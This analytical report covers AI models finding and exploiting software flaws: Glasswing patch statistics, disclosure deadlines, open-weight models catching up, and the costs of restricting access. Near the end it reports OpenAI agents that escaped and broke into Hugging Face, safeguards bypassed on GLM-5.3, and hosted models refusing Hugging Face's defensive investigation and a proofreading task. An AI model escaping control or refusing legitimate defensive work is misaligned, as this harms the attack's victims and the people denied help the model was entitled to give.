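Project Glasswing provides the best public evidence on whether early access leads to repairs, because Anthropic publishes a count of what happens to the open-source flaws its models find. So far, the models have found far more flaws than have been fixed.

### From candidate to patch

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. It had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

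Anthropic applied that second percentage to the whole group and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws:

6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

Most of this figure is extrapolation. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, and the other 2,779 would have to come from 4,450 findings that nobody had checked. If the reviewers started with the most convincing findings, the confirmation rate for the rest will be lower. If that rate were 40%, the total would be about 2,900. On the other hand, the projection leaves out any flaw that the model rated too low.

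By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day disclosure period had not yet passed and that some projects release fixes without announcing them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

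The table compares all reported flaws, of any severity, at two dates. The May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard text on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), and the later ones come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
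| Patches Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but seven months after the launch it was only about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, and some of the rest will turn out to be false alarms.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". The German site KIberblick compared the two counts in *Glasswing* (2026) and found that 217 findings have the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while maintainers have released patches for 629. The higher number is the better measure of repairs.

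The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between September and November because Anthropic had cleaned up its list. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings. VulnCheck also took the increase as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but the duplicate count doesn't measure that.

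VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. It considers this evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if patches had arrived in time or attackers had easier ways to break in.

### Companies that repair their own code

Fixing flaws goes better when the organization that finds them also owns the software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, and it can send updates straight to users.

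Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using the weaker Opus 4.7. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and must go through coordinated disclosure.

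Less information is available about the other Glasswing partners. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic got this number from a survey of only some partners and expects the true effect to be at least five times larger. The number shows how many flaws partners found, not how many they fixed, and most of these companies patch their products without saying which model found the flaw.

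Teams from nine British public organisations spent a month using frontier models to scan code that their departments had already published. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The departments fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. By posting a comment on a proposed code change, a stranger could have used one flaw to run commands on a system that helped build an important public service.

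The £13,000 doesn't include the staff who checked the results. The government also concluded that many models do about equally well at scanning code if people set up the work properly. Defenders could therefore do much of this work without access to a restricted model.

One round of fixing also isn't enough. In November, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to Shao. Some may be in code that Mozilla has written since the spring, but others were probably there when it tested Mythos Preview. OpenAI's figures for Firefox, like those for the Linux kernel, include flaws and exploits but not patches.

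### What happens to a report

When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, one of the outside firms normally tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. Reviewers then check whether a fix already exists and write a private report to the maintainers, with a suggested patch where possible. Anthropic also tries to agree on a manageable pace with the maintainers before it sends many reports to one project.

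If the maintainers don't reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It usually waits 45 days after a patch is available before publishing full technical details. From January 2027, these periods will shrink to 15 and 30 days respectively, and the main deadline will also become shorter. A maintainer who is making progress can get an extra 14 days. The target for a flaw that attackers are already using is seven days.

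During all this time, outsiders can't see what Anthropic has found. The company therefore publishes a commitment for each finding, the kind of cryptographic fingerprint it used in April:

1. Anthropic describes the flaw in a document with a fixed format. It includes the project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the proof of concept.
2. It runs the document through a public formula called SHA-3-512, which produces a string of 128 characters, known as a hash. A change to a single letter of the document would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document.
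3. It publishes the hash in a ledger while the document stays secret.
4. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the document. Anyone can run the same formula and check that the result matches.

A matching hash proves that Anthropic hasn't changed its description of a flaw since it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. Independent proof of the date requires an old copy of the ledger.

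Commitments partly address Schneier's objection, but only for findings whose documents are eventually published. By November, some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without being fixed or published. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers of the affected software 30 more days, after which Anthropic will publish the reports.

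Anthropic is shortening its deadlines because it sees others finding the same flaws more often. VulnCheck reports that in one case, a team called AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, is moving more slowly in the same direction. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team will publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists. This period will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Software makers had warned against an immediate cut. They feared that attackers would learn of unfixed flaws, that staff would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, and that some companies would stop trying to meet the deadline.

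### Where the work piles up

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". By November, outside firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, or 17%. They confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers as reviewed reports. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, and many were waiting because nobody had time to report them.

Projects can now bypass this queue by joining OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, which sends them the model's findings without human review. These findings and other direct reports made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports by November. Maintainers get the information sooner but have to check it themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

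The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, joined in October. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an automated email early on 5 November listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's analysis rated one of the vulnerabilities as medium and the other 44 as low. Checking all 45 at two hours each would take one person more than two working weeks, not counting the time to write patches.

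Stenberg doesn't blame Anthropic for the volume, since the project had asked for the scan and other people with capable models would probably have reported the same issues. But according to VulnCheck, curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published by then because they weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. KIberblick could not check these numbers, which come from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg. It also recounts that in May, hours of checking reduced five "confirmed" Mythos findings to one minor flaw.

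Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, while the OSS Scanner reports were unreviewed, so the rate doesn't necessarily contradict curl's experience. Anthropic also counts a finding as real if it duplicates a known flaw or if the maintainers don't intend to fix it. A bug can be real without being a security problem, for example if only someone who already controls the computer can trigger it.

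People also disagree about how severe the flaws are. The specialists Anthropic hired had mostly agreed with the model's ratings, but KIberblick cites a later analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers know better than hired reviewers how people use their software, but they have a reason to play down its flaws. Inflated ratings can lead volunteers to spend their limited time on the wrong flaws.

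AI-written reports have improved since 2025, when they were mostly useless, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But a good report makes more work for maintainers than a bad one, because they have to act on it. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Since October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what its maintainers call an "avalanche".

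Models can also write patches, and Anthropic attaches one when it can. This saves time only if the patch is correct. The Hacker News cites research by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems, so someone has to review the patch and test that it doesn't break anything else.

The main limits on fixing open-source software are therefore the work of checking reported flaws and the time maintainers have. Large companies can afford more people to check and fix flaws, and for their products the slowest step may be installing the patches. Anthropic's dashboard can't measure installation, because it tracks patches only until maintainers release them.

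A shorter deadline puts pressure on companies that could fix a flaw quickly but choose not to, and it warns users sooner. But it doesn't give volunteers more time, so for a small project already working as fast as it can, it will probably make details of more unfixed flaws public. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic's overdue reports have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

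### How a fix helps attackers

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so fixes from Glasswing protect users who install them but put everyone else at greater risk for a while.

Mythos Preview took 31 minutes to produce its first proof of concept for a disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*. The proof of concept crashed the computer without taking it over, so Axios was only loosely correct when it reported in June that the model had written an exploit in that time. Within six hours, the model could crash Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws in the test. The eight complete exploits took longer, about 18 hours in all according to SecurityWeek.

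Firefox was easier because its source code is public. The researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches. It built its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic sells to the public, built two. Safeguards on the public version may block such work, but the result suggests that restricting Mythos doesn't fully protect people who patch late.

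If a hospital installs updates once a month, a patch waits 15 days on average, which is 20 times as long as Mythos Preview needed for all eight Windows exploits. Attackers also have to find the hospital and get into its network, since these exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Even so, a monthly schedule no longer makes sense as it did when specialists needed weeks to work out an exploit from a patch.

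The researchers advise defenders to install patches faster, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026). Project Zero goes further and assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch is released. Silvanovich calls this assumption "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Project Zero no longer waits an extra 30 days for patches to reach users before it publishes details of a flaw. In its view, the wait gave people a false sense of secrecy.

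Anthropic still keeps such a waiting period, which will last 30 days starting in January. The wait makes sense against attackers who don't have a strong model and would have to rely on a published explanation, but it does little against attackers who have one.

For serious flaws in systems connected to the internet, defenders should now aim to install a patch within hours. Many can't do this safely, because an untested update can break equipment such as X-ray machines. They need protection that doesn't depend on the patch, such as switching off the faulty feature for a few days or separating the machine from the rest of the network. Software makers can help by testing updates more thoroughly before release, so that customers trust them enough to install them automatically.

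### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some weaknesses have no quick fix. Encryption and digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If an AI model finds a faster way to solve one of these problems, every program that relies on it becomes less secure, even if the program's code contains no mistakes.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two such results from work with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Neither result affected any system in use.

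The world is already replacing its older public-key methods with new ones that should resist quantum computers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that this is about the best time to gain a powerful new way to test the candidates, unless AI breaks all of them. A weakness in HAWK, one of the candidates, is easy to deal with before anyone depends on it.

A flaw in a cryptographic method already in use everywhere would be much harder to fix. Experts would have to agree on a replacement and change the standards, and then every browser, bank card and server that used the old method would need an update. Devices on both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can drop the old one. Anyone who had already recorded encrypted messages could still read them years later, because the update wouldn't change their copies. For reasons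 like these, Anthropic exempts flaws that require a change to a technical standard from its 30- and 45-day deadlines.

In early December, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to a summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Unpublished results, not the papers from July, had prompted the NSA's public warning that week. Nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, despite rumours online.

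The discussions began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article reposted on the forum LessWrong (interstice, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

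In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause, but had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, replied to the calls for restraint (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

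The disagreement depends mostly on how soon someone else would make the same discoveries. If that would take years, a pause keeps a dangerous method out of reach while people replace the old encryption. If it would take months, a pause mainly leaves defenders unsure which methods they can still trust. Anthropic already sees more software flaws being rediscovered, which favours the shorter estimate. Mathematical discoveries could take longer to repeat, but several companies reported rapid progress at about the same time, so it is risky to count on years.

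The need to check results is another reason not to leave the work to a very small team. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was much harder to judge. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts still have to confirm that it addresses the right question. If only a few people can see a claimed weakness, an error may go unnoticed for longer, and governments and companies could spend a lot of money replacing a sound method.

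Publishing a full attack on a method that billions of people use would still be reckless. It is possible to tell people to move to newer encryption without explaining how to break the old kind, as the NSA roughly did in its public warning. This resembles coordinated disclosure on a much larger scale, but the usual deadlines of 30 or even 90 days would be far too short. Secrecy with no deadline, however, gives the owners of old systems little reason to hurry.

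## How long does the head start last?

The time defenders have to repair ordinary software also depends on how soon someone else gets an equally capable model. A competitor might build one and keep it on its own servers, or someone might publish the weights of one. The ability could also leak from the first developer if thieves copy the weights or another company trains its own model on the first model's answers. A competitor that keeps its model on its own servers can still screen requests and close accounts, but nobody can take back weights that are public or stolen.

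### When a competitor catches up

Anthropic was never far ahead of OpenAI. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. About three weeks later, AISI published results for GPT-5.5, which finished the simulated network "The Last Ones" about as often as Mythos Preview had. In Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, a source familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber called it roughly on par with Mythos.

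These early comparisons made the models look closer than they were. Epoch AI points out that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, while Glasswing partners got a much stronger one in April. Epoch AI's rough estimates, based on its combined index of hacking benchmarks, put the April version 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

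OpenAI closed the rest of the gap over the summer. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. By July, GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media. Anthropic's lead in writing exploits therefore lasted about three months.

Once two companies have similar models, an attacker can try whichever has the weaker safeguards. Public safety then depends on the safeguards of every company with a comparable model, and Anthropic controls only its own. Anthropic's restrictions still help somewhat, because each well-protected model leaves attackers one fewer easy option.

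### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It gave each model 70 of its narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and its standard token limit. For each open-weight model, it then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models even when it was new. AISI estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and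 September 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong on short tasks but generalise less well, which would explain the longer lag on the simulated network. AISI is more cautious because when a model gets stuck halfway through a network, testers can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

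A model a few months behind the best can be much less capable. AISI estimated in February that the length of the tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can complete tasks a little over half as long as the best model can (2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 0.55), and a model seven months behind can complete tasks about a third as long. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since substantially exceeded that rate. If closed models keep improving faster than AISI estimated, the same lag in months will mean a larger gap in skill.

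Open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The lower price matters less for difficult targets, because a weaker model may fail every time.

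AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may have been slightly shorter. It also warned that the result could not be used to predict how soon open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open model came close to Mythos Preview's level in August 2026, well before a simple projection would have suggested. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, ordinary progress would have brought closed models to its level in November 2026, and open models, four to seven months behind, would have followed between March and June 2027.

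### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together between those dates. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It didn't achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

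Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval for its success rate from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks without help if someone gave it initial access. They had reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April, so on this measure an open developer caught up in about three and a half months.

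The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either kind of attack.

### Has an open model reached Mythos Preview's level?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a staged release in which Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after publication, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

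GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 two months earlier, although both use the same base model. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the new model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). But KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai itself considers the model weaker at the deeper stages of exploitation. In Z.ai's comparison, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and solved 247 ExploitGym tasks, while GLM-5.3 solved 130, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

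Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) think the head start is over. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they write that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic benefits if people think a competitor's model is dangerous, but it has less reason to exaggerate how close a free model comes to its own restricted one.

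Others found a larger gap. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar test. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after being told not to, so its scores on tests built from old flaws may be too high.

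CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index and estimated six to seven months. The difference matters a lot because Mythos Preview appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3, whereas six or seven months before, in January or February, the best public closed models were still far worse at writing exploits.

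GLM-5.3 is probably somewhat less capable than Mythos Preview overall but comes close in writing exploits. The head start on that skill effectively lasted a little under five months, from the April announcement to the end of August. Some partners had a few more weeks.

Defenders kept some of their advantage in August because OpenAI released Astra, a much stronger model, within days of the release of GLM-5.3's weights. As long as approved defenders keep getting better models than attackers have, they can look for the flaws that next year's open models will find. But each new model also starts a new race, and defenders may not have finished the repairs from the last one.

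#### Finding flaws without a frontier model

The head start was probably much shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, two studies found that even small open models could reproduce most of the flaw analyses Anthropic had published. Reproducing an analysis is easier than discovering a flaw, because the flaw is already known to exist. But GLM-5.2 also beat Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, at detecting a common website flaw that lets one user see another's data. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep, which ran that test, told SC Media that open models still lacked Mythos's most consequential abilities.

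Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from the money that Anthropic and others had suddenly put into searching. If the money was the main cause, well-funded attackers could have started a similar search with older models.

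### Stolen weights and copied answers

If someone had stolen the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the head start would have ended that day. The outsiders who got into the model that month could use it but did not have a copy. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thought it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued this autumn that the world would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of danger. He based this on how little seemed to have happened in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

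In October, researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October", and reports of hacks increased. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert also describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, though an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. One can't tell from the many disclosures in one month whether attackers had found the flaws first, or which models anyone had used.

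Lambert's comparison also leaves out the time between April and August. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Mozilla and other partners had spent months fixing the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. That head start may be why September was quiet, so the quiet doesn't show that a leak in April would have been harmless.

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, as long as it has enough access to collect the model's answers. In distillation, it sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using Fable's outputs in this way to improve Kimi K3. The security company Graphistry had suggested that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from American models, and Z.ai did not respond, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*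 (2026).

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general benchmarks than on ExploitBench. Fable's classifiers block most advanced hacking requests, so its answers would contain plenty of programming but few exploits. If this is right, safeguards on a public model slow down competitors as well as attackers. The timing leaves some doubt, because Fable 5 came out only five weeks before Kimi K3 and was offline for part of that time, so Moonshot AI would have had to collect and use the answers quickly. Kimi K3 might also have scored this way simply because Moonshot AI hadn't trained it to write exploits.

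Blocking hacking answers may not be enough to preserve the head start. Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's hacking ability as "emergent", a result of better coding, and Anthropic had said much the same about Mythos Preview. If general programming skill leads to hacking skill, a competitor that distils only harmless programming answers may still end up with a model that can write exploits. It is unclear how much of the recent progress in open models comes from distillation, and therefore how much longer the head start would be without it.

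### What four or seven months are worth

Suppose Mythos Preview could find 1,000 serious flaws in a set of programs, and defenders fix 15% of the remaining ones each month. The share left after *t* months is

0.85^t

which gives 52% after four months and 32% after seven. At the lower end of AISI's range, attackers with an equally good open model would still find about 520 of the flaws, and at the upper end about 320.

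This assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers write new code all the time. If they add *a* flaws each month for every 100 that existed at the start, and defenders fix a share *r* of the total each month, the number remaining per 100 is

a/r + (100 − a/r) × (1 − r)^t

| Fixed each month | New flaws each month, per 100 at the start | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
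| 5% | 0 | 81 | 70 |
| 15% | 0 | 52 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 24 | 8 |
| 15% | 5 | 68 | 55 |
| 15% | 15 | 100 | 100 |

The speed of repair matters more than the exact lag. Defenders who fix 30% of their flaws a month have fewer left after four months than those who fix 15% have after seven. With five new flaws a month, the total never falls below 33 however long the head start lasts, and with 15 it doesn't fall at all. A longer head start helps most if programmers also check new code before they publish it.

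A steady 15% is probably too optimistic for much open-source software. By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported, although many of those reports were recent. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because people tend to fix the easy flaws first. The flaws left after seven months may be in abandoned projects or in equipment that nobody can update.

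The calculation also counts a flaw as gone once a fix exists, but machines that haven't installed the fix are still vulnerable. And it assumes that attackers would find exactly the same flaws as defenders. If the attackers' model finds different flaws, much of the repair work won't stop them. The head start has done more good than the table suggests if their model finds only the easiest flaws, which defenders have mostly fixed.

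## What does restriction cost, and who pays?

While a restricted model is out of attackers' reach, most defenders can't use it either. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes "differential access", which means giving defenders better AI tools than attackers have. It warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers steal, download or build a capable model while the organisations they target still can't use one. Under the proposal, developers would promote low-risk tools to everyone, check the users of riskier ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a select few defenders. Project Glasswing resembles the last of these approaches.

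### Defenders without access

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, estimated what firms outside Glasswing missed by comparing 13 large American firms that had Mythos Preview, including Anthropic, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. Before the launch, a firm with access disclosed about 29 flaws a month. In the six months after, it disclosed about 36 more a month than it would have if it had followed the Chinese firms' trend. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and the firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

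Access may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic chose which firms got access and China has its own disclosure rules. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms that also lacked access at first, the increase was only about 40% and much less certain.

It isn't clear that firms without access suffered more attacks. In the products of firms with access, attackers exploited about 6.5 newly disclosed flaws a month before and after the launch. That number did not change significantly relative to the 26 other firms, though it is too small to rule out a moderate effect. If Mythos Preview didn't noticeably reduce attacks on the firms that had it, the others probably haven't lost much protection so far. The benefit could come later, because attackers had probably prepared many of this year's attacks before April.

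Excluding Chinese firms also affects people elsewhere. According to Mosk, the Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly routers and cameras, which they use in large networks of infected devices. Such a network could attack a European company that owns no Chinese equipment. But Chinese law requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, so a router maker with Mythos could give the government a stream of unfixed flaws. Anthropic could instead let outside researchers use Mythos to examine the routers. The manufacturer wouldn't have access to the model, but it would still have to report any flaws the researchers told it about.

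Independent researchers lost less than one might expect. Many earn money from bug bounties, and they suddenly had to compete with companies' own security teams using Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They were also no more likely to stop working. Even among the 981 people most exposed, the loss was about one flaw per person every two years. The study did not measure the researchers' income, and part of the decline may have started before the launch.

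Outside reports to the Glasswing firms also roughly tripled overall, mostly because of people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Newcomers could evidently find many flaws without Mythos Preview, perhaps with the help of public models.

Wider access might help volunteer maintainers less than its supporters hope. Projects like curl already receive more reports than they can handle, so they most need time. Small organisations have a similar problem. *Asymmetry by Design* points out that many defenders lack the staff and skills to use AI tools even if they can get them. Restriction probably hurts most those who could use a strong model well but weren't selected, such as small security firms and independent specialists. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe adds start-ups that build tools for other defenders. If a start-up's product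 sends security questions to Fable and a weaker model answers, all its customers get worse protection.

### When safeguards block the defender

In July 2026, commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face says the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker.

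Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers, so neither the attackers' data nor the stolen passwords left the company. Staff used the model to do in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Hugging Face has the staff and hardware to run a large model, while a small clinic would probably have to hire someone.

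Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called it "infuriating" that a company under attack from OpenAI's models couldn't use those models to defend itself. (Willison was guessing that OpenAI's models were among those that had blocked the company's defensive work.) Fable had also declined to proofread the article and passed it to a weaker model. Chinese open-weight models seemed to have no such limits, and anyone could probably train away any they did have. Willison saw a risk that limits meant to make people safer "are having the opposite effect".

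In April, Willison had supported the restriction on Mythos Preview, calling extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". It makes sense to withhold an exploit-writing model from the public for a few months and still object when public models refuse to help the victim of an attack.

The July episode is weaker evidence that safeguards fail to stop attackers. The attackers were OpenAI's own agents with their safeguards reduced, not criminals with an open-weight model, so the incident also shows why a developer might want safeguards. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation, though much worse than the best closed models at writing exploits, so defenders can do some important work without the strongest model.

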